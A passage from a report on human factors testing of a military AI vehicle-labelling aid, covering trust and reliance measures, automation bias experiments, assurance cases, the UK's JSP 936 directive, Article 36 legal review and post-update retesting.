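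One of the sample requirements from the assessment phase is that analysts should predict at least 70% of the aid's errors in unfamiliar clips. An analyst who predicted an error every time would pass, so the requirement also needs a limit on false alarms, perhaps 20%.

Prediction tests give direct evidence on explainability. They also support governability, because an analyst who knows when the aid usually fails is more likely to notice unusual behaviour. If an update changes the aid's pattern of errors, the team should repeat the test with new clips, because even analysts who understood the old version perfectly may be cautious at the wrong times.

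People who can predict an AI system's output may not make good decisions with it. In experiments published in 2020, Zana Buçinca and her colleagues found that results from tasks in which people predicted an AI system's output did not predict results from tasks in which they used it to make decisions. People's ratings of trust and preference didn't predict the decision-making results either.

### Trust: TOAST and its limits

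The Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST) measures trust, which is an attitude, rather than reliance, which is a behaviour. It has nine statements, four about whether the person understands the system and five about how well the system performs, and each group is averaged separately. In *Initial validation of the trust of automated systems test (TOAST)*, Wojton, Porter and colleagues (2020) found this two-part structure in both a military-affiliated and a civilian sample. Scores on the two parts also predicted scores on related constructs.

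According to *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems* (Porter and Fealing, 2022), the TOAST scale met a need in defence, where researchers could previously gauge trust only by observing reliance. Observation can't show whether a soldier uses a system because she trusts it or because her orders leave her no choice, and TOAST helps to distinguish the two. But a scale that predicts scores on related constructs may not predict how often someone will accept a wrong label.

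Other trust scales have the same limitation. In *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’*, Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues point out that trust may not predict reliance perfectly, even though designers routinely use trust as a goal. They studied whether the most popular scale, which dates from 2000, could bias people's answers.

The right amount of trust depends on the system, so a project misuses TOAST when it treats a higher score as a better result. In the district, only 27% of the aid's military labels are right, so a high score from analysts who check those labels would be a warning that they trust the aid too much. The scale is more useful for finding mismatches between analysts' ratings and their behavior. If two analysts both give the aid 6 out of 7 for performance, but one accepts nine of ten wrong labels and the other accepts two of ten, they need different help,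 and the unit's average trust score would hide that difference.

The table grades the five measures on reliability, validity and use with military AI, in the same order as before. A measure is reliable here if the same person gets a similar score twice under similar conditions. The last column gives a judgement about which principles each result can inform.

| Measure | Output | Grade | Principles it can inform |
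|---|---|---|---|
| SAGAT | Share of questions answered correctly | *limited, good, close* | Lawfulness, explainability |
| SPAM | Speed and accuracy of answers | *limited, limited, close* | Lawfulness, explainability |
| NASA-TLX | Perceived workload from 0 to 100 | *good, good, close* | Responsibility, governability |
| Prediction test | Errors foreseen and false alarms | *untested, limited, close* | Explainability, governability |
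| TOAST | Two average ratings of trust | *limited, limited, close* | Explainability, weakly |

### Counting reliance

People can rely on a system too much or too little, and both mistakes have led to deaths. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, warn that automation bias erodes a user's meaningful control of an AI system. Over-reliance contributed to the Patriot missile accidents of 2003. The opposite mistake is algorithm aversion, in which people reject advice they should have taken. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, give the example of the USS Vincennes, which shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. In their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

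A measure of reliance must therefore separate the system's correct outputs from its incorrect ones. Suppose analysts in a trial judge 200 labels, of which 170 are correct.

| | Aid right | Aid wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst accepts | 162 | 18 |
| Analyst rejects | 8 | 12 |
| Total | 170 | 30 |

If the analysts replace every wrong label they reject with the right one, and every correct label they reject with a wrong one, the final label is right in 162 plus 12 cases, or 174 of 200. That is 87%, compared with 85% for the aid alone. A supplier could present this as proof that human oversight works, even though the analysts accepted 18 of the 30 wrong labels, or 60%.

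Even the two-point gain depends on the analysts correctly replacing the 12 wrong labels they rejected. If they corrected only 8 of them, the team would score 85%, the same as the aid.

The 60% figure is also uncertain because it comes from only 30 wrong labels, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 42% to 75%. If these labels were like those in the earlier example, in which the aid mislabels 49 civilian vehicles as military in one shift, between 21 and 37 false reports would reach the intelligence cell.

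That interval assumes 30 independent judgements, but repeated judgements by one person tend to be alike. A common correction divides the number of judgements by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of wrong labels each analyst sees and *ρ* is the correlation between one person's judgements. With a correlation of 0.3, 30 judgements give a much less precise estimate if they come from a few analysts than if each comes from a different analyst.

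| Who judged the 30 wrong labels | Equivalent independent judgements | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 30 analysts, one label each | 30 | 42% to 75% |
| 10 analysts, three labels each | 19 | 38% to 79% |
| 3 analysts, ten labels each | 8 | 29% to 85% |

Given a choice, a team should recruit more analysts rather than show more clips to the same few. With only three analysts, even the last interval is too narrow, because three people are too few to estimate how much analysts vary across a whole force.

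Overall accuracy can also fall after a change that a commander would want. Suppose that after further training, the analysts accept 136 of the 170 correct labels and only 6 of the 30 wrong ones. The team's accuracy falls to 80%, below that of the aid alone, but the number of errors it accepts falls from 18 to 6. A commander might accept the extra checking time if most of those errors were civilian vehicles labelled as military, but might not if most of the newly rejected labels were correct warnings of armoured vehicles near friendly troops. The assurance case should include both acceptance rates and the consequences of each kind of mistake, and give accuracy only alongside them.

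The trial also needs analysts who work without the aid. If they score 90% on the same footage, the aid has made the work worse.

### Experiments on human oversight

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or an adversary. They could change their answer after receiving advice from an AI system or a human analyst, described as either extensively tested or still undergoing tests. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right.

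People who knew least about AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with moderate knowledge and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But they counted every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so these rates measure willingness to follow advice, which is good or bad depending on the advice.

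*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of the quality of final results, covering 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39).

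The outcome depended on whether people or the AI were better at the task. The combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations where people were better, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 where the AI was better. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, the AI was 73% accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying birds. People were 55% accurate on the reviews alone and 69% with the AI. On the birds, they were 81% accurate alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

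Whether the vehicle aid is more accurate than a person depends on the type of label. The aid may well outperform a tired corporal across all the vehicles in a shift. But most of its military labels are wrong, and an analyst with a replay and a second camera angle could easily do better on those. This supports having analysts check the military labels, but only weakly, because results varied enormously between experiments, most participants were not soldiers, and the AI systems dated from 2023 or earlier.

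Newer experiments with military participants give more encouraging results, though the measurements have some limitations. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues repeated the aircraft test with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated civilians aged 25 or under from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. Counting only the trials where the advice was wrong, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for background and practice scores. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, but this made little difference to the civilians.

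Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the difference, but they say the study cannot prove it. People were not randomly assigned to West Point, and AI changed rapidly in the three years between the two surveys. The cadets were also much better at the task before receiving any advice, with 77% correct during practice compared with 52% for the civilians, who were barely above guessing.

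The study also reports that cadets and civilians rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of trials, and concludes that aversion was much more common than automation bias. This conclusion is questionable because the study appears to have included trials in which the cadet's first answer already matched the advice. If 236 cadets each did five easier rounds and received AI advice in 44% of them, there were about 519 such trials, close to the 516 the study analysed. Cadets who already agreed with correct advice had nothing to change, but would have been counted as rejecting it, so the 44.4% probably overstates aversion considerably. A team running a similar trial should count a rejection only when the analyst and the aid disagreed.

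*Black Box Warfare* (2026) came closer to real military work. The researchers built a detailed replica of an AI system used in targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel (abstract reproduced in Schneier, 2026, *AI for Military Support*). Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI system, especially when many civilians might die. The researchers found no automation bias, but he cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

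The result is good evidence against the assumption that soldiers automatically defer to a machine. But comparing approval rates for two sources shows which source people prefer, not whether they catch the machine's mistakes. A person could be slower to approve every AI recommendation and still be no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. To measure how well people catch mistakes, researchers have to plant some and count how many get through.

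Short experiments may also miss the conditions in which over-reliance develops. The advice in the West Point test was right or wrong at random, so cadets had good reason to stay alert. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An analyst who has seen thousands of correct labels may therefore be less careful than a cadet who has seen ten pieces of doubtful advice.

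None of the three aircraft and targeting experiments measured errors of omission, in which operators miss a problem because the machine does not alert them. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their design could not detect these errors. In the example system, analysts could make this error with the two military vehicles per shift that the aid labels as civilian, because nothing prompts them to check those labels. A trial should therefore include long stretches of correct labels and a few military vehicles that the aid misses.

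### Do explanations improve reliance?

Many buyers expect an explanation of each output to help operators decide when to trust it. The Israeli experiments support this view. When participants received more detailed information, they no longer responded differently to the AI system and to human officers. The researchers also report that explanations encouraged more thoughtful evaluation. In civilian work published in 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and her colleagues found that explanations could reduce over-reliance when they made a difficult answer much easier to check.

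Sceptics of AI explanations have the broader evidence. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence scores significantly affected the performance of people working with AI, and they suggest that researchers give the topic less attention. In a 2021 experiment, Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, in which the most effective designs encouraged people to question the output and verify it independently, while simplistic or hard-to-follow explanations could increase misplaced trust.

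The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. In the Israeli study, closing the gap between AI and human sources meant that participants became relatively more willing to act on the AI's information. This is dangerous when the information is wrong, and the approval rate alone doesn't show whether participants were acting on right or wrong information. An average across 106 experiments can obscure the benefit of a few useful kinds of explanation if many others are useless.

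The evidence best fits the idea that an explanation helps when it lets the operator check the answer against something other than the AI. The explanation "labelled military because of its shape and colour" gives the corporal nothing to check and may make a wrong label more convincing. A reference image beside a replay of the vehicle lets her see that the supposed gun barrel is a ladder. This idea would explain why Vasconcelos and Bansal got different results, although no experiment with military analysts appears to have tested it directly.

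A project can test on its own screen whether extra information helps analysts reject wrong labels. The team would compare three versions: a plain label, a label with a written reason, and a label with a reference image and replay. Each version would use different but equally difficult footage, and the order would vary between analysts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the acceptance of wrong labels from 60% to 40%, the team would need about 100 independent judgements of wrong labels per version. If 24 analysts each judged five wrong labels per version, that would give 120, which allows somewhat for the similarity of one person's judgements. The team should also count how many correct labels analysts reject and time each check, since a replay that adds ten seconds may be useless for a vehicle that is in view for 30 seconds.

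Analysts may dislike the screen design that best reduces over-reliance. In 2021 Buçinca and colleagues tested designs that made people think before accepting an AI's answer, for example by having them decide first. These designs reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did, but people gave the lowest ratings to the ones that reduced it most. The assessment phase showed that having analysts label every vehicle before seeing the aid's answer would take at least 4.6 hours of each shift, so the unit might do this only near the village. If the trial shows that labelling first halves the number of wrong labels analysts accept there, a poor satisfaction score is not a good reason to drop it.

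## Acceptance: assembling the evidence for safety, legal and ethical review

By the end of the demonstration phase, a project has task analyses, hazard lists, usability reports and trial results. The people who decide whether to accept the system usually did none of this work. In Britain they include the owner of the safety risk, a lawyer and a senior official who answers for the ethical risk. The team has to show them how each result bears on their decision, usually with an assurance case.

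### An assurance case for governability

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), written for American defence, organises all the evidence around explicit claims and divides the work into preparing, establishing and maintaining assurance. For the example system, the claim under governability is that a trained analyst can stop wrong labels from being passed on. This wording is almost impossible to disprove, because one alert analyst performing well on one day would make it true. The team therefore specifies version 1.4 of the aid, the training in the contract and the last two hours of a shift, and divides the claim into sub-claims that must all hold. The results below are invented.

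| Sub-claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts have time to check military labels | With three labels at once, 1 of 93 checks was late | Nobody tested longer convoys |
| They recognise wrong labels | 20 analysts rejected 170 of 200 | They knew they were in a trial |
| They notice when the aid starts to fail | 18 of 20 turned the labels off within ten minutes of a planted fault | The fault was an obvious one |
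| They can find and use the off control | All 8 analysts in the last usability test did so unaided | Eight is a small sample |
| They are allowed to use it | A written order, and interviews with analysts and sergeants | One sergeant still counts rejections as delays |
| A rejected label goes no further | Test software rejected 3,000 labels and none reached the intelligence cell | The test left out the backup radio link |

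The evidence supports lower figures than the table suggests. If each analyst judged ten wrong labels, and judgements by the same analyst correlate at 0.3, the 200 judgements carry about as much information as 54 independent ones. The 95% interval for the rejection rate then runs from about 73% to 92%, so the team should claim 70%, not 85%. At 70%, about 15 mislabelled civilian vehicles would reach the intelligence cell each shift, rather than about 7, and whoever accepts the system should see both numbers.

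Multiplying the percentages to get an overall success rate would count some failures twice, because an analyst who turned the labels off in the planted-fault trial had already noticed the fault, found the control and felt free to use it. The separate sub-claims still help explain why an analyst failed and decide what to retest after an update.

Each doubt needs an owner and a decision. An engineer can test the backup link in a morning, and the commander can order the sergeant to stop counting rejections. The doubt about obvious faults is harder to resolve because a fault could be subtle in more ways than the team can test. The team could run one more trial with a fainter fault, restrict the aid to tasks where a second source confirms every report, or ask the risk owner to accept the doubt in writing.

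### How a case fails

An assurance case can be long and well organised but still wrong. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors, and that the people preparing it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. A team that expects its system to pass tends to collect evidence that it does. Someone outside the project should therefore challenge the case before anyone signs it.

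Safety evidence for AI often leaves out the context in which the system will be used. Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025), in *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, reviewed 22 demonstrator projects from a safety programme at the University of York, in fields from healthcare and shipping to mining. Only one, on an AI aid for the Welsh Ambulance Service, had applied a method for understanding the wider work system. It used observation and interviews to study the people, tasks, tools, organisation and surroundings. Another project, on drivers taking back control from automated cars, called its framework human-centred but studied little beyond the driver and the AI.

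Preston and colleagues found useful human factors work elsewhere. Several projects consulted users or other stakeholders, and three used STPA, a hazard analysis method that examines the whole control structure. The reviewers also judged, in hindsight, where a human-centred approach would have helped. For a fruit-picking robot, for example, they could not tell whether the hazard list covered the full system. These judgements are reasonable, but they don't show that the extra work would have prevented an accident. None of the 22 projects was military, and the reviewers work at the university that ran the programme.

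The European Defence Agency reached a similar view in its 2025 white paper, which experts from industry, universities and ministries wrote as "food for thought" rather than as a standard. Its human factors chapter describes seven levels of a defence system, from the single task up to international regulation, and warns that designers often use people as the main backup for technology. It recommends modelling scenarios that strain this backup, such as fatigue, boredom, a failed communications link or an incapacitated operator. However, the objectives of the white paper's six test phases cover data, models, performance and compliance but don't mention operators, so a project that followed only those phases could complete them all without testing whether a bored analyst notices a fault.

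Unrepresentative crews are harder to spot, because reviewers may see only "20 trained analysts" in the trial report. If all 20 were imagery school instructors working by day, their 85% rejection rate would be weak evidence of how corporals would perform on a night shift. Units also tend to send people they can spare or want to show off. The case should state how the team chose the analysts, how long each had served, when they last slept and how many dropped out.

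Evidence from an older version can mislead even when the new one is more accurate. The planted fault produced about seven wrong military labels in ten minutes. Suppose the supplier retrains the model and the new version, when it fails, mislabels only one civilian vehicle in ten. Analysts would then see two wrong labels in ten minutes, much like an ordinary bad patch. The fault could run for a whole shift, producing 98 wrong labels instead of 49 and sending about 15 civilian vehicles to the cell instead of 7. The result of 18 out of 20 would therefore hold only for the old version.

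### Showing that failures are rare

Safety engineers often want failure rates below 1%, and the evidence for such a rate is expensive. As with the number of users in a usability test, the chance that *n* independent trials all succeed is (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the failure rate. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, the team needs enough trials for a run of successes to be unlikely if the rate were 1% or higher:

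0.99^*n* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 = 298.1

The team therefore needs 299 trials without a failure. If it allows for a failure or two, it needs many more.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The team must choose a column before it starts testing. If it plans 299 trials, sees a failure and then continues to 473, it has given itself two chances to pass, and its confidence is below 95%. The test can also reject good systems. One with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, would have a 78% chance of failing at least once in 299 trials.

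Software can go through thousands of trials overnight, so the team could test 3,000 rejected labels. Trials with people are limited by staff and time. A planted fault can surprise an analyst only once, so 299 trials need 299 analysts, and a force may have only 200. With four simulators and one shift a day on each, the trials would take 15 working weeks, longer than the three months between updates.

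A more basic obstacle is that the analysts in the trial accepted 15% of wrong labels, so their true failure rate is far above 1%. A larger trial would measure that rate more precisely but wouldn't lower it. People doing difficult visual work under time pressure often fail more than one time in 100, and an honest case has to start from the rate they achieve.

Projects usually respond by adding another barrier. If a second analyst reviewed every accepted military label and also caught 85% of the wrong ones, about one civilian vehicle per shift would get through instead of seven. That assumes the two analysts make unrelated mistakes, but a lorry half hidden by trees is hard for both. If the second analyst caught only half of what the first had missed, about four would get through. The team should measure the combined catch rate with pairs of analysts instead of multiplying two rates from separate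 trials.

Another possible barrier is an automatic warning when the aid's error pattern changes. The team can test the warning thousands of times without a person, and then needs only a smaller human trial to see whether analysts act on it. The team can also concentrate its human trials on the worst conditions, such as dusk, fatigue and long convoys. Good results there suggest that failures are less likely in easier conditions, but analysts may become inattentive during long quiet periods, so these need at least some trials too.

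Another option is to compare the new system with the old way of working. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), better known as JSP 936, suggests it may be possible to argue, as part of assurance, that the AI adds no more risk than the people or technology it replaces. The comparison needs a measured baseline, because few units know how often their analysts currently report a civilian vehicle as military. It also needs to account for how much footage the unit watches. If the error rate stays the same but the unit uses the time it saves to watch three times as much footage, the number of civilian vehicles wrongly reported in a shift rises from 7 to 21.

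### What JSP 936 requires

JSP 936 applies to all UK defence projects that include AI, with exceptions for low-risk office tools. Its first example of a system within scope is software that detects and identifies objects in surveillance material, so it clearly covers the vehicle aid. The directive uses "must" for compulsory actions and "should" for recommended practice, a distinction that is important for human factors.

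Each major defence organisation, such as the Army or the procurement agency, must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer to make sure that assurance is in place for its AI projects. The organisation's board sends an annual statement of AI ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence, to the ministry's second permanent secretary, one of its most senior civil servants. The senior responsible owner of a medium- or high-risk project must tell the officer about it. Large projects, and those with significant ethical risk, should also have an ethics manager and an independent check.

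By October 2025, 17 organisations had nominated an officer. The UK Ministry of Defence said its work on responsible AI was at a "formative stage" at that point and that the officers do not develop, test or certify systems. An officer's annual statement is therefore evidence that an organisation has a process, but not that anyone competent has judged whether the analysts in a particular trial were representative.

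An ethical risk assessment is compulsory at the start of a project and whenever a material change alters the overall risk. The team gives impact and likelihood a combined rating, which determines who must approve the project. The organisation itself can approve projects with minor or moderate risk. A major risk requires approval from a defence-level body such as the investment committee, and a critical risk requires approval from the second permanent secretary or, exceptionally, ministers.

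The rating is for residual risk, which the directive defines as the severity of the risk when its controls are in place and "working as intended". The main control on the vehicle aid is the analyst, so the rating depends on human factors evidence. A team could rate the risk of a mistaken attack as minor, and approve the project locally, if it assumes the analyst catches every wrong label. If it uses the trial result instead, in which the analyst missed 7 to 15 wrongly labelled civilian vehicles per shift, it might rate the risk as major and have to send the project to the committee. Reviewers should ask for the measured performance of every human control that a residual rating relies on.

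The UK Ministry of Defence makes several human factors duties compulsory:

- A project must follow a recognised human-centred design approach throughout the system's life, including updates in service.
- It must identify its users and write human factors requirements with acceptance criteria.
- It must involve users in testing, including after the AI is retrained.
- It must analyse how functions are divided between people and AI, to show that no accountability gap exists and to support safety cases and legal reviews.

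"Users" here includes people affected by the system, which gives a project a firm reason to consult former residents of a district as well as analysts. The directive says that projects "should" carry out training needs analysis and use suitable human factors methods, but it requires neither. It doesn't list approved methods or set a minimum level of human performance. It also refers projects to JSP 912, the ministry's general human factors process, which it states does not specifically address AI. A project could meet every requirement with a weak method and a small trial, so the approver has to judge the quality of the evidence.

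The second part of the directive, which contains guidance, was due in 2024. *Supporting Resources*, a page on a military ethics website developed with the ministry's research laboratory, lists it as an ethical risk assessment toolkit not available to the public. *The UK's AI Principles*, on the same site, recommends starting with a five-question primer in its first appendix. Suppliers have to ask their contact in the ministry for access. They can also consult the Defence AI Centre's *AI Practitioner's Handbook*, which Whittaker, in *AI and Defence*, describes as a guide to developing AI in line with JSP 936.

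The public version of the first part, version 1.1, dates from November 2024. The ministry promised to review it at least every two years, so a project should check for a replacement. The Military Aviation Authority's more specialised *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025) covers AI in safety-related systems, including those that influence an aircraft's flight path. The vehicle aid only labels video, but an update that let it steer the drone towards a suspicious lorry would probably bring it within that guidance.

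Two outside analysts, Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow, reviewed the directive's requirements in 2026 and identified eight areas of difficulty in applying them, including the adequacy of evidence and human-AI interaction. According to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, they concluded that the directive provides a foundation for governance but that the ministry still needs better methods, guidance and skills to carry it out.

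### Legal review under Article 36

Article 36 of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. The duty applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts one, and it binds Britain and most other NATO members. The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews new weapons under its own policy.

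Lawyers disagree about whether the article covers software that only supports decisions, such as the vehicle aid. A cautious ministry would review the aid anyway, because a legal problem found at this stage does much less harm than one found after a strike.

The reviewer needs to know how people will use the system in practice, which a supplier's specification rarely covers. For the vehicle aid, human factors evidence should answer these questions:

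- How long does an analyst have for each label, and how many labels arrive at once?
- How often does the analyst and aid together report a civilian vehicle as military, in each setting where the force will use them?
- What do analysts and commanders believe a report means, and do they know when the aid is likely to be wrong?
- How quickly can someone withdraw a false report, and does the withdrawal reach the commander before an attack?
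- Do crews keep to the limits on use when they are busy?

Error rates can change the lawyer's advice, even if the supplier reports 95% accuracy. Suppose analysts accept 95% of the aid's correct military labels and 15% of its wrong ones. Each shift then produces about 24 reports of military vehicles, of which about 7, or 30%, concern civilian vehicles. A rule allowing attacks based on one report would be very hard to defend. The errors would not make the aid itself unlawful, because the law requires commanders to do everything feasible to verify a target, and they can use other sources. The lawyer might approve the aid on condition that a second, independent source confirms each target. The team would then have to test whether commanders wait for that confirmation under pressure.

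Athena AI, an Australian targeting aid, shows how legal review and human factors evaluation can support each other. *A method for ethical AI in Defence: A case study on developing trustworthy autonomous systems* (Roberson et al., 2022) reports that Athena AI's developers worked with a weapons-review firm, International Weapons Review, on an assurance framework and on compliance with the Australian targeting process. Government researchers separately evaluated the aid's human factors. The aid shows users the AI's confidence levels and the probability of blast damage. This display is useful for a legal review, but the reviewer also needs results showing that users interpret the numbers correctly.

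A legal review covers the system's normal or expected use, so even a favourable one cannot show that a particular attack is lawful. It also covers only the system as it was when reviewed. The lawyer and the test team should therefore agree in advance which changes require a new review, such as a new region, a smaller crew or a model that fails in a different way.

### American oversight in 2025 and 2026

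Since the 1980s, the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation has overseen realistic trials of major weapon systems, independently of the armed services that want to buy them. On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered large cuts to the director's office. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) justifies the cuts on the grounds that the office had redundant and non-essential functions that slowed the delivery of weapons. According to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), the order cut the staff from 94 people to 46, made up of 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader.

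The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, examined the results a year later in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Its figures for the testing office's authorised civilian posts add up to 89 in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026, so some of the cuts were reversed. The number of programmes the testing office oversaw also fell, from 265 in the 2024 financial year to 173 in 2025, but the number of programmes per civilian post rose from about 3.0 before the cuts to about 3.8 in January 2026.

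Staff told GAO that they now had more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both, and that this increased the risk of forces receiving weapons with undocumented shortcomings. They were describing their own workload and have an interest in more staff, but the concern is plausible for human factors in particular, because a reviewer without the right background could confirm that a trial took place without noticing that all its analysts were instructors.

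The Pentagon still bases its responsible-AI policy on its 2020 ethical principles, and the written policy has changed less than its emphasis and staffing. *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) notes that the government's AI Action Plan told the Pentagon to refine its responsible-AI frameworks and toolkits rather than abandon them. In August 2025 the Pentagon moved its Chief Digital and AI Office, which had reported to the deputy secretary, under the head of research and engineering. A new AI strategy in January 2026 put speed first and, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026), redefined part of responsible AI as using models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications.

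The Pentagon office responsible for overseeing responsible AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). The auditors also asked ten defence bodies about one AI project each. Four said that none of their project's requirements matched the department's responsible-AI tenets, and three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the AI's output (EconoTimes, 2026, *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*). The ten selected projects aren't a representative sample of the 378 that the Pentagon had reported by February, but they show that some projects went ahead without requirements that matched the tenets.

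These changes also affect allies that buy American systems. Under JSP 936, the British officer responsible must be satisfied that AI developed abroad meets UK policy. A British project buying an American version of the vehicle aid should therefore ask for the trial data, including who the analysts were, how long they had been on shift and which version they used. If the supplier can't provide this, the project will have to budget for its own trial.

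## In service: monitoring, model updates and incident investigation

Acceptance results go out of date when the model is updated, the enemy changes or the unit changes. The unit may, for example, take over a district with different farm traffic, or receive new corporals trained on a shorter course than the one in the contract.

Analysts' use of the aid also changes with experience. After six months they may know its weak spots and reject more of its mistakes, or they may go through its suggestions faster because nobody tells them which decisions were wrong. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) warns that long spells of success can lead to complacency and that people who mostly supervise a machine can lose skill. He was a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory and had worked with the Patriot air defence system for more than 35 years.

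A unit can use a small monthly check to monitor how often analysts accept false military labels. Each month, a senior analyst rechecks a random 60 of the military labels that analysts accepted, using the footage and any other source. In acceptance testing, about 30% of such labels were on civilian vehicles, so about 18 of the 60 should be wrong if the rate hasn't changed. If the unit investigates whenever the number of wrong labels reaches 26, chance alone will cause a false alarm in about one month in fifty. If the true share rises to half, each check has about a seven in eight chance of detecting the rise. Smaller changes can go unnoticed for much longer, so the unit also needs a test before each update.

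### Deciding what to retest

Repeating every trial after every update would take longer than the gap between updates. The team can instead work from what each result depended on:

1. List what has changed, including the crew, the district and the training as well as the software. For a new model, run both versions on the same stored footage and have analysts sort the labels that differ.
2. Beside each human factors result in the assurance case, write down what it depended on, such as the kinds of error, the number of labels, the screen or the staffing.
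3. Mark every result that depended on something that changed. Rank these by the harm that would follow if they no longer held.
4. Rerun the highest-ranked ones first, with the smallest test that could show the claim is now false. Set the pass mark beforehand.
5. Until the results are in, keep the old version, restrict the new one or have the risk owner accept the gap in writing.
6. Record why each remaining result still stands, and retest one of them at random in case the list in step 2 was incomplete.

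Suppose the supplier delivers version 1.5 of the aid. It recognises 95% of military vehicles instead of 90%, and mislabels 3% of civilian ones instead of 5%. Its accuracy rises from 95% to 97%, and the number of civilian vehicles with a military label falls from 49 to 29 per shift. Analysts sort the cases where the two versions differ and find that the new one rarely mislabels lorries at dusk, a mistake they had learned to expect from the old one. But 20 of the 29 wrong labels are now on trailers carrying farm machinery, in good light, with confidence scores above 90.

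| Result in the assurance case | What it depended on | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts recognise wrong labels | Kinds of error, confidence scores | Rerun first |
| They notice when the aid starts to fail | Contrast between normal and faulty output | Rerun second |
| They have time to check | Number of labels, difficulty of each check | Time the checks during the first rerun |
| A rejected label goes no further | Reporting software | Rerun overnight, since it needs no people |
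| They can find and use the off control | Screen layout | Keep |
| They are allowed to use it | Orders and supervisors | Keep, unless the sergeant has changed |

In the first rerun, 20 analysts each judge three mislabelled trailers hidden among other vehicles, and they reject 30 of the 60. If they still reject 85% of the familiar mistakes, they would miss about 1 of the 9 in each shift, as well as 10 of the 20 mislabelled trailers. The intelligence cell would then receive about 11 civilian vehicles labelled as military per shift, up from 7, even though the aid mislabels 40% fewer civilian vehicles this way. Analysts would have to reject 70% of the trailers to do no worse than before. The new version fails because 70% is above the 95% interval for their true rejection rate, which runs from about 35% to 65% after allowing for the similarity of one person's judgements.

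Keeping version 1.4 also has a drawback, because it misses two military vehicles per shift, while version 1.5 misses one. The ministry might release the new version with an hour's training on trailers, then repeat the test. Analysts also need a new prediction test, since they still expect mistakes at dusk.

The monthly check would have been slow to find this problem. With version 1.5, about 39% of accepted military labels would be wrong, but a sample of 60 would reach the alarm level only about one month in four. On average the unit would wait almost four months for an alarm, and by then the supplier would have sent another version.

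The procedure is a reasoned proposal that has not been trialled. Its usefulness depends on the quality of the list of dependencies, which is much easier to write at acceptance, when the people who ran the tests are still on the project.

### Testing as a continuing activity

*Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI* (Helmer, Boardman and colleagues, 2024) summarises a session at an international summit on military AI in Seoul. Michael Boardman argued that testing must be repeated whenever the use or setting changes, rapidly and in the theatre of operations if need be. Kate Conroy of Queensland University of Technology added that established measures, such as eye tracking and self-reported fatigue, need adapting for systems that require constant monitoring. David Helmer of Johns Hopkins University said that nobody has a validated simulation that could replace people in the many test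 cases AI needs.

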